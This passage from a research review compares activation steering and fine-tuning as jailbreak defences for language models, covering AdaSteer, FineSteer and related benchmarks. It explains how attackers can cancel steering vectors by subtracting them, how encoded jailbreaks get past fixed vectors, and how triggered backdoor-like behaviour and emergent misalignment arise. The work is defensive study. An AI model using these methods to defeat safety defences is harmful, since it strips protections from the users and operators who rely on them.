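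In practice, steering often uses large vectors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that switch a model to a particular task. A vector scaled to the size of the model's natural change in activation had almost no effect at the layer tested, while the usual, much larger vector changed both models' answers. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering, LoRA and local weight changes in two models of 7 and 9 billion weights. With all three methods, the preference for the target behaviour rose linearly only at low strengths, then levelled off. The first-order comparison is therefore least reliable at the strengths that developers often need.

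## Theory: does equal form mean equal robustness?

For many steering edits, there is an adapter that computes exactly the same thing. In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, Chen, Dong and Xie give this as a reason why a steering defence can hardly be stronger than fine-tuning against steering attacks. They argue this in an appendix, after breaking the defence AdaSteer with their own steering attack.

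### The claim as an argument

The claim takes up one sentence and comes without a proof. Written out in full, it needs three premises:

1. Every steering defence computes the same thing as some adapter.
2. Training an adapter is a kind of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can produce every model that steering can.
3. Two models that compute the same thing are equally robust.

If all three are true, for every steering defence there is a possible fine-tuned model that is just as robust. Chen, Dong and Xie draw a stronger conclusion, because they compare steering with the fine-tuned defences people actually build.

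Premise 1 holds for constant vectors, removed directions and probe targets, but not for gates that switch a vector on abruptly or edits that apply only to chosen tokens.

Premise 2 depends partly on definitions. Chen, Dong and Xie classify steering vectors optimised towards target responses as fine-tuning, while Ostermann and colleagues classify learned edits to activations as steering. Under the first definition, any steering defence trained hard against attacks counts as fine-tuning, and the claim is close to true by definition. Ostermann and colleagues also call steering a distinct form of adaptation because it is local and reversible. That matters to whoever runs the model, but reversibility does not change what the model computes while the edit is active.

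Premise 3 is true if the attacker can only send text, because two models that compute the same thing give the same answer to every prompt. It can fail if the attacker interferes inside the model. If the attacker adds something along the removed direction, the next run-time edit clears it. The embedded edit leaves it in place, because it only stops the model's own matrices from writing along that direction. The steered model is therefore more robust to this attack. An adapter placed at the same points in the stream would share this advantage, but both would lose it if the attacker could write after the last edit.

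### What inclusion proves

Let S be the set of models that a developer can make by steering, F the set that fine-tuning can make, and A the set of attacks available. Write h(m, a) for the harm that attack a gets out of model m. A careful developer judges each model by its worst case, the largest value of h over all the attacks, and looks for the model whose worst case is smallest. Chen, Dong and Xie define the problem in the same way. If S lies inside F, and each attack has the same effect on a steered model and its fine-tuned equivalent, then

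min over m in F of max over a in A of h(m, a) ≤ min over m in S of max over a in A of h(m, a)

To prove this, let s be the steered model with the smallest worst case. Since s is also in F, the smallest worst case in F cannot be larger than s's worst case.

Both sets should contain only useful models, since otherwise a model that refuses everything would be the most robust in each. This restriction does not affect the proof, because a steered model and its equivalent also give the same answers to harmless requests.

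The result compares the best possible model of each kind, which may not be the model a developer gets. For example, suppose that steering can make two models, with worst cases of 0.3 and 0.4, and that fine-tuning can make both of these and two more, with worst cases of 0.1 and 0.6. The best fine-tuned model (0.1) beats the best steered one (0.3). But if training ends at the model with 0.6, the developer would have done better with either steered model. The inequality also allows a tie, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning has any advantage.

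### From the best model to the trained one

Training is not guaranteed to find the best model in F, and Zeng and Lee report that current ways of training LoRA might be suboptimal. Training for robustness is even harder because the developer must first find the worst attack and then train against it. Text is made of separate tokens, so the usual method of improving an attack by small steps works poorly, and developers train against weaker attacks instead. Chen, Dong and Xie note that training against weak attacks produces a less robust model, and that testing with weak attacks makes the model look safer than it is.

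LoRA can give a better result than full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning can produce every model that LoRA can and so, by the inclusion argument, should never do worse. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained the same defence both ways on two models. Using LoRA did not weaken the defence, as attack success rates differed by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. The LoRA versions also answered more harmless requests, 97.2 against 95.2 per cent on Llama 3 8B and 94.4 against 86.1 per cent on Gemma 2 9B. Coalson and Hong suggest that training fewer parameters may limit side effects.

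The training objective mattered far more in their work. They fine-tuned a model in rounds to give it several independent ways to refuse. In each round, they found a direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing, then trained the model to refuse with that direction and all the earlier ones removed. For comparison, they trained a variant with only the newest direction removed in each round, so the model could still rely on the older ones.

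After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, they removed all ten directions at once. Attack success rose from 0 to 1 per cent in the main version and from 0 to 97 per cent in the variant. Both are fine-tuned models with the same architecture, so the difference comes entirely from what each was trained to do. The test favours the main version, which was trained to refuse without those same ten directions. An attack that searched for new directions would be a harder test.

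Most steering vectors are calculated by averaging activations over ordinary prompts, without using any attacks. Fine-tuning against attacks is therefore likely to produce a more robust defence than averaging, but developers could also optimise a steering vector against attacks. The first comparison is between two different objectives, so the algebra of the previous section does not apply to it.

Inclusion also fails if fine-tuning may change only some of the weights. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer of a randomly generated network stays frozen, no tuning of the later layers can make it match even a one-layer target. Adila and colleagues show that steering after a block and tuning that block's output weights can each produce functions that the other cannot. In such cases we can't use the inequality to tell which method is more robust. If a developer may use both methods, the set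 of available models contains both S and F, so by the same two-line argument the best combined defence is at least as good as the best of either kind.

### Cancelling a constant

There is a more specific reason to suspect steering of being weak against attackers who can write to activations. Suppose that a defence changes an activation x by an amount d(x), and that the attacker then subtracts a constant c:

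x′ = x + d(x) − c

If the defence adds the same vector to every activation, say (0, 3), the attacker can set c = (0, 3) and get x back exactly. The model then behaves on every prompt as though it had no defence.

When the change d(x) depends on the input, no constant cancels it on every prompt. For example, if the change is (0, 3) on one prompt and (0, 1) on another, subtracting the average, (0, 2), leaves (0, 1) on the first and (0, −1) on the second. In general, the constant that leaves the smallest average squared remainder is the mean of d(x), and that average squared remainder is the variance of d(x). A constant can therefore cancel a change almost completely only if the change varies little from prompt to prompt.

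Some edits also destroy the information an attacker would need to reverse them. The probe edit in the previous section, with w = (3, 4), b = 1 and a target score of zero, moves (−1, −2) to (0.2, −0.4). Without its threshold, the edit also moves (1.4, 1.2) to that point. An attacker who sees only the edited activation cannot tell which of the two original activations it came from.

But an attacker only has to make the model comply, not restore the original model. In the two-prompt example, subtracting (0, 3) removes the whole defence on the first prompt. On the second, it subtracts more than the defence added, which may help the attacker by moving the activation further from refusal. The main limit is that large edits damage the text. An attacker who can read an activation before the edit and write it back afterwards can undo any edit at that point, even one that varies with the input. Input-dependence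 therefore stops the simplest attack but does not guarantee protection against a better one.

Fine-tuning can change activations in an almost constant way, which makes it easier to cancel, even though a change to the weights usually affects different inputs differently. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of fine-tuning that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Training shifted the final-layer activations in nearly the same direction across held-out prompts, with cosine similarities mostly in the high 0.9s (1 means exactly parallel). When the researchers subtracted the average shift, the model's alignment scores fell almost to their level before DPO.

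This result may not carry over to middle layers, where most steering defences act, because adding a constant at the final layer only makes some tokens more likely at every step. The scores also measured toxicity and agreement with preferences, not resistance to attack.

The training data seem to affect how constant the change is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject, with the models they were trained from. Training had shifted the activations by a roughly constant amount even on unrelated text, and adding more of the shift made the models write in the style of their training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the effect. None of the 33 models was a safety defence, but if safety training behaves the same way, the change made by training on only refusals would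 be easier to cancel than the change made by training on refusals mixed with ordinary answers.

Defences whose effect varies with the input are therefore harder to cancel, whether they use steering or fine-tuning. A constant steering vector is the easiest to cancel, and a trained bias with the same values is exactly as easy.

### Replies in defence of steering

Most attackers can send only text, so they cannot subtract anything. Chen, Dong and Xie accept that an attacker who can only send inputs cannot steer a model, and they limit their claim to models on their own, not complete systems such as commercial chatbots. However, on two models that accept images, they found that an attacker with a copy of the model could prepare images that worked about as well as steering it. This limit on attackers also affects only the cancellation argument. The inclusion result applies to text attackers too,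 so the best fine-tuned model is still at least as good as the best steered one wherever inclusion holds.

An edit can also use information that the weights never receive. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that subtracts a fixed vector from every token that came from a tool, such as the text of a web page or an email. The serving software records which tokens these are, whereas the model receives only markers in its text, which an attacker can imitate. A fixed change to the weights cannot use the software's record, so the inclusion premise fails for this defence. However, an operator could switch on a LoRA adapter for the same tokens, and inclusion would then hold again. The advantage comes from control at run time, which steering makes easy but which is also possible with an adapter.

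A constant edit has no detector to fool, whereas if a detector misses 5 per cent of harmful prompts, an attacker only has to find prompts like those. Russinovich makes this argument, and an attacker who knew the exact vector but could act only through tool output succeeded in 2 of 52 attempts. He acknowledges that the edit's fixed strength still determines how sensitive the defence is. Some injections got through, mostly ones that altered a detail of a legitimate action, and a fine-tuned defence stopped more of these.

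This reply is much stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A model rarely needs to follow instructions in a web page, so a defence can weaken all of them. It does need to follow most of its user's instructions, and pushing every user prompt towards refusal makes it refuse harmless requests. A jailbreak defence therefore has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, either in a gate or in the weights, and an attacker can try to make either one misclassify a request. The developer also has to trade off protection against the two kinds of attacker, because a constant edit gives text attackers no gate to evade but is the easiest kind for an attacker with access to the model's internals to cancel.

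### Predictions for each level of access

The inclusion argument applies to attackers as well as defenders. If every edit to the activations equals some change to the weights, an attacker who can make any change to the weights is at least as strong as one who can only steer. Chen, Dong and Xie attacked twelve hardened models, and the one trained against changes to all its weights resisted best. They use the inclusion argument to explain this result.

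The predictions below assume that the defences being compared refuse about the same number of harmless requests.

| What the attacker can do | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Send text | A steering edit and its exact weight equivalent do equally well. Other gaps come from the training objective or from information held by the serving software. | An edit and its exact equivalent differ by more than measurement error. |
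| Send text, knowing the model's internals | Knowing a constant vector does not let the attacker subtract it. Defences trained against strong attacks beat those made from averages. | Vectors made from averages do as well as defences trained against attacks. |
| Alter activations | Constant changes fail almost completely, whether they come from steering or from training. Changes that vary with the input are harder to cancel. | A constant change survives when the attacker subtracts it. |
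| Alter weights | Steering that exists only in the serving software gives no protection to published weights. Embedded steering and a LoRA update with the same values fail equally. | An embedded edit outlasts an identical LoRA update. |

The last row assumes that the attacker has the weights file. If a customer instead fine-tunes the model through an online service, the operator can keep steering the altered model, while the new training can change a defence stored in the weights. Steering could do better in that case, but only if the vector still works on the altered model's activations, and we can't tell from either argument whether it will.

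## Experiments: do steering and fine-tuning behave alike?

On ordinary tasks, steering trained by gradient descent does almost as well as full fine-tuning. Vectors made by averaging activations usually do worse, and most steering defences use these vectors. Researchers have also found that some fine-tuned models have learned little more than to add a vector to their activations.

### Trained steering against full fine-tuning

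Adila and colleagues tested their own advice to steer after the whole block. At every layer, they added a small trained edit to the residual stream:

h′ = h + W₂W₁h

W₁ reduces the activation h to 8 numbers, and W₂ expands these back to the size of h. Training adjusts only these two matrices, so the edit is both an adapter and a form of steering. The experiment therefore tests whether an adapter on the residual stream can replace fine-tuning every weight.

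Adila and colleagues used four models with 1 to 8 billion weights and six tasks: reading questions (BoolQ), pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande), school science (ARC-Challenge), two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and AQuA), and long nested lists of operations (ListOps). Each accuracy is the mean of five runs. They compared their method with LoRA and with representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. ReFT also trains a low-rank linear edit to the residual stream, but it constrains the matrices, and its users choose which layers to edit. Adila and colleagues applied it at every layer to match their own method.

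The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning over the six tasks, in percentage points. The last column shows a variant that trains one steering vector per layer instead of two matrices.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block steering | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

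Post-block steering trained about 0.04 per cent of the parameters in these models and 0.02 per cent in the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, it beat full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on BoolQ, WinoGrande and ListOps.

The results do not support the authors' claim that their method consistently outperforms LoRA. It outperformed LoRA on the two smallest models, but on Qwen 3 4B LoRA scored 1.7 points higher and also beat full fine-tuning. Some of the close matches also mean little. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so guessing gets half right. On Gemma 3 1B, full fine-tuning scored 51.4 per cent and steering 50.8, which suggests that neither method taught the model much.

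Steering kept up with fine-tuning on two less structured kinds of training. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow open-ended requests, judges preferred the steered Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4 Turbo 11.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.5 per cent for the fully fine-tuned model and 10.5 per cent for the better of two LoRA versions. The standard errors are about half a point, so the differences are too small to rank the three. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-weight model scored 84.3 per cent with steering and 81.5 per cent with LoRA, but this test did not include full fine-tuning.

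All of these tests compare scores, and models with equal scores can behave differently. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly might have only 20 correct answers in common. The experiments suggest that trained steering is as useful as fine-tuning for such tasks, but they do not show that it produces the same model.

### What one vector per layer misses

A single vector per layer can do no more than a trained bias, but on Llama 3.1 8B it came within a point of full fine-tuning on BoolQ, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. It fell 4.3 points short on GSM8K. The largest gaps were on Qwen 3 4B, where it scored 65.3 per cent on ListOps against 77.1 for full fine-tuning, and on Gemma 3 1B, where it scored 74.2 on BoolQ against 83.3.

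These two failures seem to have different causes. Adila and colleagues also tried a rank-one edit, which pushes along one direction per layer but by an amount that depends on the activation. It raised Gemma's BoolQ score to 83.1, almost the full fine-tuning result, so the vector probably fell short there because its push was constant. On ListOps the rank-one edit did no better than the vector (63.6), whereas the rank-8 edit reached 74.0, so that task apparently needs several directions at once.

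### Training both together

Post-block steering and changes to the block's output weights can each express functions that the other cannot, so training both together might work better than training either alone. But when Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA and a steering edit together, the two learned largely the same directions. The researchers then restricted the steering edit to directions perpendicular to the LoRA's output, which removed most of the overlap.

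The gains from the restricted combination were small. Over three models and three tasks, it had the highest score in three of the nine cases, by at most 0.6 points, and tied for the highest in two more. The paper's largest reported gain, 3.8 points, was on BoolQ with Llama 3.2 1B, where the combination scored 88.5 per cent against 84.7 for a rank-8 LoRA. A rank-16 LoRA, which trains slightly more parameters in total than the combination, scored 88.4 on that task and beat the combination by 5 points on WinoGrande with the same model. For accuracy, then, steering and weight changes appear to be mostly substitutes.

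### Fine-tuning that learned a direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for steering vectors inside fine-tuned models. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing conclusions from facts scattered through the training data. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between known cities and an anonymous "City 12345", then asked it which city that was. In another, they trained the model to consistently make either risky or safe choices, then asked it which kind it tended to make.

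In one experiment, researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA on one MLP's output matrix and recorded what it added to the model's activations at 40 tokens. Half of the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For nearly every pair of these 40 vectors, the cosine similarity had an absolute value close to 1. Almost all of the LoRA's output therefore lay along one line, although its rank allowed up to 64 independent directions.

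Absolute cosine similarity shows whether the LoRA's outputs lie along the same line, but it ignores their length and sign. Outputs of (3, 0), (1, 0) and (−2, 0) would count as perfectly similar, though no constant vector could reproduce all three. The researchers averaged the LoRA's outputs into one vector and added it to the original model. This vector matched the LoRA in early layers on a task about identifying hidden functions, but its results varied more and it generalised less well.

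Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating LoRA on the city, function and risk tasks. In the city and function tasks, the vector was added only at the codename, so these successes also depended on choosing the right tokens. Training with different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. The trained vectors also differed from the obvious choice, the average activation for the real city or function minus the codename's activation. Several quite different directions can evidently produce the same behaviour, and the experiments do not explain why training finds one rather than another.

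In another task, the model learned to make risky choices only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a constant vector at the last token produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples like those used in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, and the effect vanished when they restored the original attention queries at every layer. A constant vector can therefore cause behaviour that depends on the prompt, because later layers combine it with information from the rest of the prompt. Neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a trigger.

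### How much of the change a vector explains

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a fine-tuned model's new behaviour depends on one direction. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that does not mention it. For example, a teacher model told "You love cats" writes number sequences, and a student model trained on them comes to prefer cats too.

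The researchers calculated two average shifts in activations, one caused by the teacher's instruction and one by the student's training. The cosine similarity between them rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for control students, which were trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction. Adding the student's shift to the original model made the preference significantly more common. When the researchers reset the trained student's activations to the original model's values only along the direction of this shift, more than half of the preference disappeared. The rest must depend on other changes from training.

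The student learned the vector less consistently under full fine-tuning, and the subliminal trait transferred only with LoRA. LoRA may therefore resemble steering more closely than full fine-tuning does. Learning a vector from a teacher's output is inefficient. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that existing demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, and treats the student's task as estimating the vector from noisy evidence.

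Related evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on other subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averages the activation differences that narrow fine-tuning produces and uses the average as a steering vector to induce the broad misbehaviour. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes the weights in similar directions. This is evidence of a common mechanism, but similar weight changes need not be equivalent to adding a constant vector to the activations.

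### Two repairs of the same model

The most detailed comparison uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned only 4,096 of the model's weights on its own correct answers to maths problems. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on the 500 maths problems in MATH-500 rose from about 15 to 45 per cent.

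The trained weights were four columns of matrices in the first three layers. Each column multiplies one number in an activation, and those four numbers hardly change from token to token. One had a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so adding (0.1, 0) to its column would shift the layer's output by about (−0.27, 0) at every token. The model has no biases, but training these columns had nearly the same effect as adding them.

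Syed calculated the constant vector implied for each of the three layers and added these vectors to the original model. Syed then compared the steered and fine-tuned models' predictions at each token, which is a stricter test than comparing their accuracies. The steered model's most likely next token matched the fine-tuned model's 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 93.2 per cent for the original model. The KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was 0.010 nats per token for the steered model and 0.108 for the original.

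On 96 problems, the steered model scored 45.8 per cent and the fine-tuned model 42.7, a difference of three problems. But the steered model properly finished its reasoning in only 57 answers, compared with 69 for the fine-tuned model, so the vectors did not capture the whole effect. The result also applies only to the edit confined to those four columns. When Syed let training change the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients anywhere in the model, the 510 outside the four columns had a larger effect on their own than the 888 inside. Syed did not test whether those 510 also act as a constant.

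A different repair of this model varies with the input. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit the weights without any training. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, shows that the edit to each matrix has the form

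ΔW = uvᵀ

The edited layer therefore adds (v·h)u to the residual stream. Astra obtained the fixed direction u by subtracting average activations on productive text from those on repetitive text. The amount added, v·h, depends on the current activation, so Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, classify the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering.

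Gradient descent on the weights produced a nearly constant vector, while the method normally used to make steering vectors produced a weight change whose effect varies. This is the opposite of what the two repairs' origins would suggest, so how a developer made a defence does not determine whether a constant vector could cancel it.

The repairs also work well together, but only at the right strength. Syed combined Astra's edit with a fine-tuned edit of 139,750 weights. In tests with the longer limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1 per cent alone and 62.2 per cent with the fine-tuned edit added at half strength. At full strength, the score fell to 49.7 per cent because the model stopped reasoning too early.

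### Vectors from averages

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared steering vectors with fine-tuning and with asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. It tests how well each method makes a model's replies include a given concept, across hundreds of concepts. A language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero, for example when a reply includes the concept but ignores the instruction.

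Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Vectors calculated from averages did considerably worse, as did sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many separate features. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on the same benchmark.

Much of the improvement in steering since then has come from training the vector. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cites work from 2024 and 2025 to argue that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than averages and damage the text less. This is plausible because training adjusts the vector according to its effect on the output. Averaging doesn't take the output into account, and the resulting vector includes every consistent difference between two sets of prompts, even those that don't affect the behaviour.

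Adila and colleagues trained their post-block steering matrices at every layer on examples of the task, so their results are weak evidence that most steering defences, such as a refusal vector made by averaging, would perform as well.

### Whether a direction stands for a concept

Developers often treat a steering vector as if it represented one concept, such as refusal, and its strength as the amount of that concept. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in this way. In one version of the hypothesis, a stronger concept corresponds to a longer vector, and adding two vectors combines their concepts.

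Hewitt built counterexamples to both parts. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

A simple calculation shows how strength can select a behaviour. Suppose that a later layer receives the strength α and computes

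ReLU(α − 1) − 2·ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

The result is 0 at α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is 0 again from α = 3 upwards. A feature built like this responds only to medium strengths because the layers after the linear edit are nonlinear. Other features could respond to other ranges.

Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments prove that such vectors exist but not that they are common. An average of activations on real text might lack these properties. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and that anyone who considers them more natural should define what that means. He thereby shifts the burden of proof without showing that ordinary refusal vectors change meaning with steering strength. He also accepts that some directions may be linear.

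Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* examined more typical steering vectors, testing four steering methods on 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. If a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the matching one. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The autoencoder could partly explain this result, because its features may not correspond neatly to concepts either. But the result agrees with Wang, Engels and colleagues' finding that a model can learn the same thing from unrelated directions.

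Steering can still be useful as a defence, because a vector can change behaviour reliably without representing a concept. But developers need to test each strength and each combination of vectors, since doubling the strength of a refusal vector may not simply increase its original effect, and adding a second vector for tone may change refusal. The same caution applies to fine-tuning when the change it learns is close to a constant vector, and to LoRA adapters that an operator scales up or adds together.

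## Experiments: defence against fixed jailbreak prompts

The best steering defences cut the success rate of published sets of jailbreak prompts from more than half to between about 1 and 14 per cent, and the model still answers most harmless requests. Good fine-tuning defences achieve similar rates. However, researchers have mostly tested the two kinds of defence on different models and prompts, so these results do not show which is more robust.

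### How AdaSteer chooses a strength

A refusal vector with a fixed strength may be too weak for some jailbreaks and too strong for ordinary questions. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets the strength separately for each prompt, using two directions.

The first direction, the rejection direction d_R, comes from comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. Both groups are harmful, so the direction reflects whether the model refuses. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues instead comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

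The harmfulness direction, d_H, comes from comparing two sets of requests that the model answers, one harmless and one harmful, so only the harmfulness differs. Despite its name, the direction points from harmful to harmless.

Let h be the activation at the last token of a new prompt, and μ the average activation for harmful requests that the model answers. The prompt's positions along the two directions are

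p_R = (h − μ)·d_R and p_H = (h − μ)·d_H

Each position determines a steering strength:

λ_R = w_R p_R + b_R and λ_H = w_H p_H + b_H

To fit the formula for λ_R, the researchers took harmful prompts that the model answered and recorded how strongly they had to steer it before it refused. Prompts further from refusal needed stronger steering. To fit the formula for λ_H, they took harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and recorded how strongly they had to steer it before it answered. They then adjusted the settings with a small set of jailbreak prompts, none of which appeared in the final test.

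At every layer and token, the edit is

x′ = x + λ_R d_R + λ_H v_H, where v_H = d_R(d_R·d_H)

The product d_R·d_H is a single number, k, so v_H is k times d_R. Both pushes therefore act along the rejection direction, and the harmfulness direction affects only the strength and sign of the total push, (λ_R + kλ_H)d_R. If k is negative, a large λ_H moves the activation away from refusal.

The table gives the average strengths for four sets of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDAN and GCG are jailbreak sets, AlpacaEval contains ordinary instructions, and XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. The last column uses k = −1 for illustration.

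| Prompts | λ_R | λ_H | Total push if k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| GCG | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.13 |
| XSTest | 0.08 | 0.32 | −0.24 |

The rejection direction alone could not separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. Ordinary AlpacaEval prompts averaged −51 on it, between GCG at −26 and AutoDAN at −75. On the harmfulness direction, both jailbreak sets were at about −17 and both harmless sets were above zero.

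### AdaSteer's results and a retest

Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer with seven attack sets: AIM, AutoDAN, Cipher, GCG, Jailbroken, Multilingual and ReNeLLM. Average attack success fell from 55.4 to 8.1 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.6 to 8.3 per cent on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 69.7 to 14.1 per cent on Gemma 2 9B. (For undefended Llama, the paper prints an average that implies 61.9 per cent, but its seven separate results average 55.4.)

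AdaSteer caused at most a small rise in refusals of harmless requests. On two sets of harmless questions that sound alarming, the share answered rose from 94.4 to 97.9 per cent for Llama and from 86.3 to 92.8 per cent for Gemma, but fell from 95.0 to 91.1 per cent for Qwen.

Removing the λ_H term left attack success at 7 to 8 per cent on all three models, but Llama then answered only about 74 per cent of the harmless questions. The term therefore helps preserve answers to harmless questions but does little to stop attacks.

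Zhao and colleagues compared AdaSteer only with other defences that need no training. One was conditional steering, which uses a condition vector to determine whether to steer. It let through 36.6 per cent of attacks on Llama and 65.9 per cent on Gemma. They suggest that the condition separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones but misses jailbreaks, which imitate harmless prompts.

*PatchBench* later gave AdaSteer a harder test of side effects. For each of four models, it collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered and used a language model to write 19 harmful variants of each, such as paraphrases and translations. It also generated ten harmless prompts resembling each request, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words.

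On Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSteer raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 31.2 to 88.5 per cent, but it lowered the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered from 97.1 to 65.3 per cent. With unconditional steering, the model refused almost the same share of harmful prompts (88.4 per cent) but answered only 47.8 per cent of the neighbours. Adapting the strength therefore made the defence more selective on this model but no better at blocking harmful prompts. With AdaSteer, Mistral 7B still answered 96.0 per cent of the neighbours but refused only 77.2 per cent of the harmful prompts.

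General knowledge tests can miss almost all of this damage. With conditional steering, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.07 points, while its answer rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell by 26.3 points. Exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so they seldom trigger the steering.

### FineSteer's gate and tailored vectors

AdaSteer varies the steering strength along a single direction. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also varies the direction, and uses a separate gate that controls whether steering is applied.

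The gate uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the activations of known harmful requests vary most. These directions span a subspace. For a new prompt, the gate subtracts the average harmful activation from the prompt's activation and calculates what share of the remainder's squared length lies inside the subspace. For example, if the remainder is (3, 0, 4) and the subspace covers the first two coordinates, the share is 9/25, or 0.36. A high share means that the prompt differs from the average along the same directions as the harmful examples, and the gate opens.

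The simplest version sets the threshold so that nearly all known harmful requests pass it, and needs no harmless examples. A developer who also has harmless prompts can train the gate on both groups.

Once the gate is open, FineSteer builds a vector for the prompt in three steps:

1. Before deployment, the developer subtracts the activation for an unwanted response from the activation for a preferred one, for many training requests, and groups the resulting vectors into clusters. The average of each cluster becomes a prototype.
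2. For a new prompt, a small trained module gives each prototype a weight and adds them up. With prototypes (2, 0) and (0, 2) and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the result is (1.5, 0.5).
3. A small neural network adds a correction for details that the prototypes miss.

FineSteer blocked every AIM, AutoDAN and GCG attempt on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Across seven attack sets, it reduced the average attack success rate from 50.6 to 1.9 per cent on Llama and from 79.4 to 0.7 per cent on Qwen. Llama answered 90.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92.8 per cent without FineSteer. Llama's and Qwen's scores on two sets of maths problems stayed within two points of their original scores.

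Weng and colleagues also tested the defence on Qwen with each part removed in turn. Without the gate, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 97 to 34 per cent. With the gate but the same vector for every prompt, accuracy was 94 per cent, and the defence blocked 88 per cent of ReNeLLM prompts, down from 97 per cent with tailored vectors. The gate therefore provides most of the benefit for ordinary users, while the tailored vectors help against unusual attacks.

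Training FineSteer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 113 seconds and 16.2 gigabytes of memory. In use, it took 40.43 milliseconds per token, compared with 40.38 for AlphaSteer, a simpler steering defence.

AlphaSteer combines the gate and the vector in one learned matrix. The edit is x′ = x + αMx, and training chooses M so that Mx is close to zero for ordinary prompts and close to a refusal vector for harmful ones. This edit is affine, so an adapter can compute it exactly. AlphaSteer let through 8.7 per cent of attacks on Llama in Weng and colleagues' test. However, the matrix has many values to learn, and training it requires plenty of ordinary text. When the researchers cut the ordinary training prompts from 12,000 to 2,000, the share of XSTest's harmless questions that Llama answered fell from 88.0 to 60.0 per cent. With FineSteer, Llama still answered 89.9 per cent when the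 smaller set was used.

### Why encoded requests defeat some fixed vectors

Defences with a fixed vector did worst on Cipher and ReNeLLM prompts, which contain requests in encoded or code-like form. On Llama, one such defence, Jailbreak Antidote, blocked at least 97 per cent of AIM, AutoDAN and GCG prompts but only 63 per cent of ReNeLLM and none of Cipher. Another, Surgical, blocked 67 per cent of ReNeLLM and 61 per cent of Cipher. FineSteer blocked 99 per cent of ReNeLLM and 93 per cent of Cipher.

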